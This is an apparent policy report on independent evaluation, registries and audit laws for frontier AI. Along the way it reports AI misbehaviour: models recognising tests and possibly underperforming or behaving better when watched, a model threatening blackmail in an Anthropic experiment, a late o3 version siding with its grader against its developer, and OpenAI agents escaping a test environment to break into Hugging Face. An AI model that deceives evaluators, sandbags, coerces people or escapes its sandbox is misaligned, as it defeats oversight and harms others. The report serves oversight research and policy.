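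Evaluators who keep their questions private still usually send them to the developer's servers, in readable form, when they test a commercial model. The developer may promise not to keep the questions, and most such promises are probably sincere, but the evaluator has no good way to check. The evaluator could avoid the problem by running the model on its own computers, but few developers will hand over the weights of a frontier model. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which one did so to protect a test.

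In August 2026 Google and several partners tried a way around this using a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that encrypts the data it holds in memory. The enclave issues a signed record of the software running inside it, which each side compares with the software it expects. If they match, the developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions. The code runs only after both sides approve it, and the results go to the evaluator.

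Each side also wanted to hide some of its code. They were allowed to black out sections, provided that the hidden code could call only functions from an approved list. None of those functions can send data out of the enclave, so an evaluator can accept code it cannot read and still keep its questions from leaking.

AVERI used the system to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased questions from MLCommons, an industry body that runs AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own questions about harmful content. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the questions or answers. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and AISI had used only public material. OpenMined, the nonprofit that makes PySyft, has a multi-year grant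 from Coefficient Giving and had early support from Google, Microsoft and Meta.

The protection was incomplete. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), some of Google's code was too hard to convert, so the parties could not inspect or restrict all of it. AVERI knew this and went ahead with the pilot. An enclave's guarantee also depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not colluding against the user. In this pilot, Google was both the developer and the cloud company, and its services signed and verified the record of the software. A government testing Google with secret questions about cyberweapons would want a different cloud company.

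The encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost, while legal work and code review took far more effort. The pilot was a useful demonstration of the method, but the public learned nothing about the model from it, because AVERI's report to Google was confidential and nobody published a safety score. American officials have also shown interest in the approach. Agent Scout (2026), a technology news site, reported that CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined in April.

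### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a very hard test for the best models. In December, OpenAI reported that its new model, o3, had scored just over 25%, when earlier models had scored less than 2%. The public learned only after this that OpenAI had paid for the test, according to Fortune (2025).

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, which it owns. It had the questions and solutions for all of them except a planned set of 50, for which it would get only the questions. Epoch may test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's role, which it requested before the November announcement and received shortly before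 OpenAI presented o3.

The mathematicians who wrote the problems had the most reason to complain. Most believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to a post reported by The Decoder. The contract allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor, but Epoch admitted that it had not done so systematically. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised in January 2025.

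In its reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the forum post that drew attention to the funding, Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. There is no evidence here that OpenAI broke that agreement. But the agreement, as Epoch described it, didn't cover other ways a company can benefit from having a test, such as trying several versions of a model on the problems and releasing the one that did best.

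When OpenAI announced o3's score, Epoch had no finished problem set of its own to check it against, as it was still finalising its 50 protected problems when it published the explanation. It promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. The benchmark's current pages state that OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it. Readers can now take OpenAI's involvement into account, though OpenAI still owns the problems it commissioned.

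Keeping FrontierMath private protects it from leaks, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the problems. In June 2026 Epoch released a new version after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12, which left 338, of which only 12 are public. It would help if an independent group of experts could inspect the full set under a confidentiality agreement that no tested company controls.

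### Two scores for one model

In September 2026 the nonprofit ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gave Astra's best scores as 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came mostly from the harness, the software that connects the model to the games.

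With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself and loses the rest of its reasoning between requests, whereas with the Provider Adapter harness, OpenAI's own system preserves the model's hidden reasoning across requests and condenses long conversations.

The two headline scores also came from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. Comparing the harnesses at the same level is fairer.

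| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model's reasoning effort made little difference to the result with OpenAI's features in place, but a large difference without them. Without the features, low effort gave a worse result than no reasoning at all.

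Journalists soon compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the earlier score came from the Standard harness, and conceded that TNW had published the same comparison without a warning. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement.

Both harnesses are valid, but for different purposes. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies under equal conditions, and a buyer choosing between models may want that score. A regulator checking whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability should generally prefer the higher score, because criminals will not limit themselves to a neutral harness.

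An outside evaluator may not know how to get the higher score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect in July, when OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so poorly. The company had a commercial reason to look for a better score and publish it. If the test had measured skill at building weapons, OpenAI would have had less reason to disclose that the official score was too low.

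### How much a clean run of tests proves

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 300 chances to do something forbidden and it never does. This does not show that the failure rate is zero. Let *p* be the probability of a failure in each run, and suppose the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the 95% upper bound on *p*, set that chance equal to 5%:

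(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 clean runs, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. If the true failure rate were above 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs would be less than 5%.

A 1% failure rate may be tolerable when the failure is a rude answer, but it would mean 10,000 failures a day in a service that handles a million comparable requests daily. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. Those runs cost little for short questions and a great deal for agents that work for hours.

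The arithmetic also holds only if the runs are independent and resemble real use. If an evaluator writes 30 prompts and tries each ten times, it has 300 runs but has tested only 30 situations. Dubois and colleagues describe 400 Cybench runs that covered 40 tasks. Attackers are a bigger problem, because they search for the rare prompt that works and then reuse it. A regulator can learn little from an average failure rate about how long that search would take.

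### Models that recognise a test

These calculations are useful only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. A model that recognises a test might avoid misconduct it would otherwise commit, or hide an ability that would lead its developer to restrict it.

This can quickly weaken a result. If a model recognises 270 of the 300 runs as tests and behaves well in them for that reason, only the other 30 are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and the evaluator usually doesn't know which 30 they were. Even with no failures in those 30, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate.

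Tests sometimes reveal by accident that they are tests. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks. Its error messages exposed a file path containing the word "benchmark", and researchers discovered this only later. Reviewers can find that kind of mistake by reading transcripts, but they can't find every case in which a model recognises a test, because the model may not write anything that shows it.

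Redwood Research has argued that current assessments of whether models behave as intended are less reliable than developers claim. It says that models probably recognise many of the tests, that evaluators may not have drawn out their full abilities, and that a model could underperform without being caught. Running more tests adds little if they all share these faults. The argument concerns the weakness of the evidence and does not establish that current models are deceiving anyone. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that evaluation results are still among the industry's best evidence on safety, which is compatible with Redwood's view.

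Badly designed tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reported that in 2025 AISI criticised many studies of scheming for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. In one well-known experiment, Anthropic's researchers got a model to threaten blackmail after deliberately closing off its other options. The experiment showed that the model could do this under pressure, but could not measure how often it would happen in ordinary use. A control condition, such as the same scenario without the pressure or without signs of a test, would help an evaluator find out what caused the behaviour.

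### What the developer still has to supply

Outside evaluators with good software can test any model the public can buy. They need the developer's help to test a model before release, or to test a version without the usual refusals. The Cybench result suggests that such a version may be necessary to measure hacking ability. The training that worked best against sandbagging also requires permission to modify the model. Even in ARC Prize's higher-scoring runs, OpenAI kept the preserved reasoning hidden, so ARC Prize could score the moves but could not read all the reasoning behind them.

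Tests of the finished model may miss problems that arose earlier. Apollo has argued that a model could show signs of scheming partway through training and stop showing them before release. Apollo had access to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, which it needed to compare the model's behavior at different stages. According to MINT Research, in one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version.

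Inspect Scout and Docent could also help an evaluator search the records of a model's ordinary work for signs that it behaves differently in tests, but only if the developer shares those records or a regulator has the legal power to demand them.

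## Registries of models, developers and auditors

A regulator cannot demand records from a developer or ask about a model that it does not know exists. Some governments therefore keep a model registry, an official record of AI models or the companies responsible for them. California will also keep an auditor registry, a public list of the people and firms allowed to check whether AI companies follow state law.

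| | EU list of models | China's service filings | New York list of developers | California list of auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who files?** | The developer | The company offering the service | The developer, if its revenue is large enough | The auditor |
| **What triggers filing?** | Training compute above a threshold | Offering an influential service to the public | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | Offering, selling or conducting an audit that the law covers |
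| **What goes in?** | Evidence that the model meets the condition | The type of service and algorithm, and a self-assessment | Names, addresses, owners and contacts | Contact details, qualifications and methods |
| **Who can read it?** | The Commission reads the notice; the public gets a list of models | The regulator reads the filing; the public gets a list of services | The state reads the statement; the public gets a list of companies | The public, except for trade secrets |
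| **What does the regulator do with it?** | Applies extra safety duties | Screens services for security and content | Finds out who is responsible and bills them for oversight | Handles complaints and removes offenders |

### Model records in the EU and China

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning capabilities that could cause serious harm across the EU. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that the model will cross it. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative,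 even one below the threshold, based on factors such as test results or the number of users. It must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current while protecting trade secrets, but the Act sets no deadline for the first list.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, keeps its records largely to control what the public sees online. Rules from 2022 require a company whose algorithm can shape public opinion or mobilise people to file details of it within ten working days of launch. Rules from 2023 extended this duty to generative AI services and added a security assessment. The regulator had 302 generative AI services on file at the end of 2024. A list of frontier models would be far shorter, because the Chinese rules apply regardless of the company's size or the compute behind the model. But the 2023 rules exempt systems that a company doesn't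 offer to the public in mainland China, so a developer can build a very capable model for its own use without filing under them.

### New York's register of developers

New York registers companies instead of models. Its RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The article names OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that must register, but Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that neither the law nor the state's announcement names any company. Developers have until 1 January to register, so any count of entries before then is provisional.

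The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. A developer of such a model must register if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement.

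Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* lists what the statement must contain: the developer's names and addresses, its main owners, and three people the state can contact. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns, or has owned in the previous five years, at least 5% of it. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%, which few shareholders reach. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if something material changes.

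None of these items describes a model. The office that runs the register can require more information, so it could add model names later. For now, the details are on developers' own websites. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model, with the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. A regulator who wants a full list of models would have to collect these reports from each company.

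The penalty for not registering is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The state's attorney general can separately seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act's main reporting duties and $3 million for later ones. Infobae reported that a state spokeswoman gave no details of how New York would act against companies that fail to register.

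The office announced its first full-time hire only in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help it review developers' safety frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the centre is backed by $55 million in donations and capital. Registered developers share the office's costs, but they can't choose a different regulator if they dislike its findings, so the office depends on them less than an evaluator depends on a developer that hires it.

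### One model's path through the records

Suppose a developer plans a model called Heron, with 400 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 20 trillion tokens of training text. A common estimate of training compute is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. The 6 stands for about two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the model. Heron therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 4.8 × 10^25 operations.

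Heron will cross the EU threshold about a fifth of the way through this training. The developer can see this from its plan, so the two weeks for notifying the Commission start before there is a finished model to test. At 4.8 × 10^25 operations, Heron is below New York's threshold, but New York also counts later training. If the developer uses another 5.5 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning (training by reward), the total reaches 1.03 × 10^26 and Heron becomes a frontier model there too. If the developer has already registered because of an earlier model, its entry need not change.

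At first, the Commission has only the developer's figures. An official could check them against the hardware by calculating compute as the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that speed they achieve, times the seconds they run. For example, 50,000 chips rated at 10^15 operations per second and running at 40% of that speed for 28 days perform about 4.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the notice. The official still needs honest records of the chips and the days from the developer or its cloud supplier.

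With Heron on the list, the EU AI Office can request the technical documentation that the Act requires the developer to keep, and it can evaluate the model with help from outside experts. Suppose it commissions an evaluation that finishes on 3 March. On 20 March the developer retrains Heron to refuse fewer requests and releases it under the same name, so the evaluator's report now describes a model that customers no longer use.

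The update may not appear in either registry. Commission guidelines from 2025 treat further training by the same developer as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the developer does not have to file a new notice, though it must keep its documentation up to date. In New York, the developer must publish a new transparency report if it has "substantially modified" the model, but the Act leaves the developer to describe in its own safety framework how it decides when a change is that large.

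A registry could close part of this gap by recording a hash of each model's weights, a short code that changes if any weight is altered. An evaluator could then state exactly which version it tested. But the hash would stay the same if the developer removed a filter or gave the model new tools, which can matter just as much as changing the weights. A useful entry would therefore also have to identify the model's safeguards and tools.

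### Models that never reach the register

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested internally. New York tries to cover such use by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internally used models. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that the summaries are quarterly under current guidance. The state may share them with other government bodies, but they are exempt from its public records law, so independent evaluators have no right to read them.

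The Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so a model that a Californian company trains and uses only in California appears to fall outside it, even if the company is on the register.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to New York within 72 hours, but the definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company, as OpenAI's did in July, that would not count as a loss of control unless somebody was hurt. The state might never receive a report of such a breach if the developer concluded that the agents had not deceived it in the required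 way.

Compute thresholds miss some capable models. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made this objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on frontier models. In his veto message, quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. A developer can, for instance, train a small model on a large one's answers and get much of the large model's ability with far less compute. A model can also perform better without extra training, as GPT-6 Astra did when ARC Prize changed the harness.

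Even so, regulators have a good reason to use training compute, because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. A compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide which models to look at early, as long as the regulator can add others later, as the EU AI Act allows the Commission to do. In New York, a start-up with billions in investment but no sales could train a model above the threshold and stay off the register because of the revenue test. It would still have to publish a basic transparency report and report incidents.

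### California's register of auditors

Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates the auditor registry, on 9 September 2026. He signed it together with SB 813, Senator Jerry McNerney's law on the audits, according to the reporter Richard Ramos.

The enacted text, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2029 to open the registry. From that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can design a weapon would not obviously qualify. But California already requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so an evaluator who checks a developer's compliance with its framework could well need to register.

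An auditor must give the agency its business name and contact details, the California laws it audits under, any certifications, and a description of its services in at most 500 words. It must also file its standard operating procedure, including the standards it applies and the reasons to believe its methods are accurate. It may redact trade secrets. The agency publishes this information with a registration number, which the auditor must show in its advertising.

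The law does not require an auditor to list its clients, investors or sources of income, so the registry won't show whether an auditor earns most of its money from one developer unless the agency adds that requirement by regulation. The registry also does not hold the audits. The auditor gives its report to the company it audited and keeps the supporting records for ten years, and AB 1405 itself does not require anyone to send the report to the state or the public. The auditor must disclose the audit's limits in the report, including any part of the planned scope that it did not assess and any important gap in its access.

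Annual fees may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the system. The only public estimate of that cost is for an earlier version of the bill, dated 9 July 2025, under which the agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The bill stalled in committee that August, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*, and the law that passed a year later differs in several ways. If the estimate still held and 40 auditors paid the full cost, each would owe $125,000 to $250,000 a year, a serious burden for a small nonprofit. The fee could be much lower, because the law also covers audits of ordinary AI systems and may attract many more firms, and because the legislature could pay part of the cost.

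### Independence rules for auditors

AB 1405 bars an auditor from a covered audit if a financial, business, employment or other tie "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. Reasonable payment for the audit does not by itself count as such a tie. California therefore keeps the auditee-pays model, in which the audited company chooses and pays its auditor.

The law also covers self-review, which the evaluators' own published rules mostly omit. An auditor may not conduct a covered audit that requires it to evaluate its own work, including any system, control or assessment that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the company. Under this rule, Apollo would probably have to decline a covered audit of OpenAI that depended on the test environments the two built together. The rule is harder to apply to advice, because an evaluator that recommended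 a threshold, which the developer then wrote into its framework, could argue that it had not designed anything.

Individuals may not seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the audited company while they are taking part in the audit. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee examined in July 2025 would have banned such jobs for another 12 months, but the enacted law has no waiting period. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer can therefore conceal this, write a lenient report and apply the week after the audit ends. The law is stricter about people moving from developers to auditors. A firm may not assign anyone to an audit who, within the previous 12 months, held a job at the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

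The law treats licensed accountants and accounting firms as meeting these independence rules if they comply with their profession's own standards. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its existing procedures. The large accounting firms can therefore follow rules they already know, while a nonprofit such as METR would have to comply with the new ones.

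An auditor may not stop its employees from reporting its violations to the attorney general, the state's Labor Commissioner or the agency, or punish them for doing so. TechNet and other industry groups objected to an earlier version of this protection because existing law already covers whistleblowers, and they thought a second set of rules would confuse people. The protection applies only to an employee with reasonable cause to believe that the auditor is breaking this law, so it does not cover one who reports that the developer is hiding something.

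Members of the public can also report misconduct. The agency may investigate a report and obtain the information it reasonably needs. If it finds a violation, it can refer the case to the attorney general and remove the auditor from the registry, but before removal it must give the auditor written notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem. AB 1405 sets no fines of its own and does not require routine inspections of auditors' work. The agency will therefore depend heavily on complaints, and those best placed to complain are the auditor's staff and the audited company, which has little reason to report an auditor for being too lenient.

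### Registering auditors before there are standards

BSA, the Business Software Alliance, first sent a letter of concern saying that the industry was still developing and that audits were expensive, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1405*. By July 2025 it opposed the bill, as did the California Chamber of Commerce. BSA argued that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards for conducting audits, a robust framework for auditors' professional conduct, and enough resources. It was especially worried about a separate bill that would have required companies to commission audits of automated decision systems.

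If nobody agrees on what a competent audit involves, state registration can make an auditor look more reliable than anyone has shown it to be. An auditor with weak methods can fill in the forms as easily as a good one, and its client can then tell customers that a state-registered auditor found no problems.

Supporters thought registration would help the standards develop. TechEquity Action, an advocacy group, argued that a new field needs structure to grow and that a registry would help document good practice. BABL AI, an auditing firm whose head testified for the bill, similarly argued for clear criteria on independence and conduct, though it stands to gain business if audits become routine. The Judiciary Committee also cited a 2024 report in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, observed that audits were already under way while standards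 were still in development. The agency recommended that auditors without agreed standards show their methods so that others could judge them. AB 1405 follows this advice by requiring auditors to publish their procedures.

BSA's complaint about professional conduct is much weaker than its complaint about standards, because the bill was an attempt to supply the missing rules of conduct. On standards, the law requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", so it requires very little of them where none exist. The agency must also state prominently that registration is not an endorsement, but this may not help much, since Oakland Privacy, which supported the bill, praised the registry as a place where businesses new to audits could find someone to hire.

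The agency can adopt further professional standards by regulation, and it has two extra years to do so before the registry opens. Without those standards, it could still remove an auditor for an undisclosed investment or a forbidden job negotiation, but it would find it much harder to remove one for a poor audit because it would have no agreed standard for judging the work.

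## How regulators commission and use outside evaluations

A government that wants an outside check on a frontier model has four options. It can test the model with its own staff, use legal powers to have it examined, make the developer hire an evaluator, or license private firms to do the checking.

| | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? | Who sees the full report? | What can follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
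| **Test by AISI or CAISI** | The institute does the work itself | The government | The institute and usually the developer | No legal penalty |
| **Evaluation under the EU AI Act** | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw the model, and large fines |
| **EU Code of Practice** | The developer | Usually the developer | The developer; the AI Office gets what confidentiality allows | The developer finds it harder to show that it complies with the Act |
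| **Illinois audit, from 2028** | The developer | The developer | The developer and auditor; the state and the public get a redacted copy | Civil penalties if the developer has broken the law |
| **California SB 813** | The developer, if it wants a verifier | The developer | The developer | The verifier can lose its official status |
| **FRONTIER Act (a bill)** | The developer, from licensed verifiers | The developer | The verifier reports to federal overseers | The verifier can lose its licence |

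### Testing by the state

Britain's AISI and its American counterpart test models under voluntary agreements, and neither has statutory power to demand access to a model. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to their new models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI have since made similar agreements.

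The institutes can draw on secret intelligence about weapons programmes and cyberattacks that few private evaluators will see. Much of what they find must also stay secret, because details of how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers.

Evaluators such as AISI can do little about a bad result. If AISI found that a model would help an amateur shut down a hospital's network, it could warn the developer, brief ministers and publish a summary, but it would have no power to delay the release. AISI was also unable to test GPT-5.5's final safeguards, whereas a regulator with a right of access could have insisted on those tests.

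Developers often fix what the institutes find, as OpenAI did with the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. A company has good commercial reasons to patch a security hole, but much weaker reasons to postpone a profitable launch because a government tester is uneasy about it. If it refused to delay, ministers could apply only informal pressure.

### The European Commission's own powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it can examine a model without its developer's agreement. If the EU AI Office examined Heron, the imaginary model from the discussion of registries, it would normally begin by asking the developer for documents, which Article 91 allows it to demand. It could also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.

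Article 92 lets the AI Office run its own evaluation of Heron when the documents don't settle whether the developer has complied, or when the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Office, can prompt a systemic-risk investigation by issuing a formal alert. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It can demand access to the model through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model, or by other technical means, including the source code. When it demands access, it must give its reasons, set a deadline and warn the developer of the fines for refusing.

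If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can order the developer to reduce the risk. It can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer just for refusing access, so an evaluator it appoints is in a far stronger position than one that has to negotiate its own access.

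The Act requires these experts to meet the same criteria as members of the scientific panel, including independence from every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. If the Commission reads "independence" strictly, it may have to exclude evaluators such as Apollo and METR, who are among the people who know these models best, and rely mostly on academics and its own staff.

The Commission has also bought expertise through tenders. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, divided into six lots, with subjects including chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. METR and Transluce give the AI Office this general kind of help. But a contractor that designs a test for the Office has not examined any company with it. The Office still has to decide to open an evaluation and choose who will conduct it.

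Article 92 does not require the Commission to publish its findings, and the Act obliges officials and their experts to protect trade secrets. A hospital or an insurer might therefore learn nothing from an evaluation unless the Commission acted on it publicly. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

### Outside evaluators under the EU Code of Practice

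The AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, but they may do all the evaluation themselves. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets stricter requirements. Signing is voluntary, and developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

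Signatories to that chapter promise that qualified, independent outsiders, as well as their own staff, will evaluate their models for systemic risk. The promise has two exceptions. A developer may skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as another model that has already been through the process. It may also skip it if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days.

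Both exceptions are reasonable, since many models differ little from their predecessors and there are few qualified evaluators. But under the first, the developer initially judges whether its new model is as safe as the old one, which is much of what an outside evaluator would have examined. The second could reward a developer for offering evaluators bad terms. If every good evaluator refused a contract that gave the developer control over publication, the developer might report that its search had failed.

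The AI Office can see when a model has had no outside evaluation. A signatory to the Code must give the Office a report on each model and attach any outside evaluations, as far as confidentiality agreements permit. If there were no outside evaluations, the developer must explain which exception it relied on. The Office can then ask for more information or evaluate the model itself. It cannot fine a company merely for breaking the Code, but a signatory that does not keep its commitments must prove in some other way that it meets the AI Act's requirements.

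### Annual audits in Illinois

On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which made Illinois the first American state to require annual outside audits of large frontier developers. The requirement applies to companies above the same compute and revenue thresholds as New York's register. It takes effect on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws of this kind (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

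Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by both chambers, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have employed or contracted with experts in frontier model safety, and neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. Anthropic could not hire Goodfire for this audit in 2028 if it still held its stake in the firm.

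The Act does not define "financial interest", so although a shareholding clearly counts, it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would. The audit provision also lacks the ban on self-review that California adopted in AB 1405. An auditor in Illinois could apparently help write a developer's safety framework and later check whether the company had followed it, as long as its report disclosed any conflicts of interest that the staff involved had.

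The audit covers compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which requires the developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident of certain kinds. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to giving outside testers three weeks with each new model before release, but gives them only three days. The auditor must describe the deviation, explain it and recommend improvements. If the developer had committed to only three days, the auditor would have no deviation to report, even if testers could learn little in that time.

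The provision doesn't require the auditor to test a model. Another part of Section 10 may still lead the auditor to do so, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a developer says publicly that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, an auditor checking compliance with the whole section would have to look at the evidence for that claim and might want to repeat some of the tests.

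The Act refers to auditing compliance with "this Section", which is narrower than the developer's obligations under the whole Act, as Levi and colleagues describe the audit's scope. The duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours is in a separate section, Section 15, so an auditor would not necessarily have to check whether a developer had illegally concealed one.

The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect real secrets, but they will also make it harder for an auditor to defend a disputed finding months later, when it no longer has the documents.

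Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The audit provision entitles those officials only to a redacted version, even if they ask for the report. The developer makes the redactions and must justify them as far as it can without revealing what they conceal. But the Act exempts any unredacted report the state holds from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, presumably during an investigation.

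Only the attorney general can enforce the law. According to Levi and colleagues, a court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and failing to commission the audit counts as a violation. A company with revenue just above the $500 million threshold would pay at most 0.2% of its revenue for a first violation. A critical report gives the attorney general a signed account of what the company did wrong, but it does not stop the company from releasing a model.

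A developer may be able to comply with the Illinois Act by following a federal law instead. An earlier version of the bill would have let the state designate a federal law with audit requirements at least equivalent to its own. A developer that declared it would follow that law would count as complying with the Illinois Act, and any violation of the federal requirements would also violate the Illinois Act.

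As of December 2026, no American law requires outside audits of frontier developers, but that will change from 2028 unless Congress intervenes. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) confirms that neither California's nor New York's frontier law requires an independent audit. In Europe, developers must submit if the Commission decides to evaluate a model, but only signatories of the Code have promised to bring in outside evaluators themselves.

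### The case for licensed private verifiers

Illinois does not require auditors of AI developers to hold a licence. Under some other proposals, a government would set safety outcomes and license private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check whether developers meet them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls her version "regulatory markets". Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, calls his "private governance" and compares it to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's idea into model legislation.

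*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay by the legal research organisation LawAI, summarises the case for private verifiers before criticising it. Supporters argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that detailed government rules will soon be out of date. They say private verifiers are closer to the technology and, because they compete for business, have a reason to keep improving their methods.

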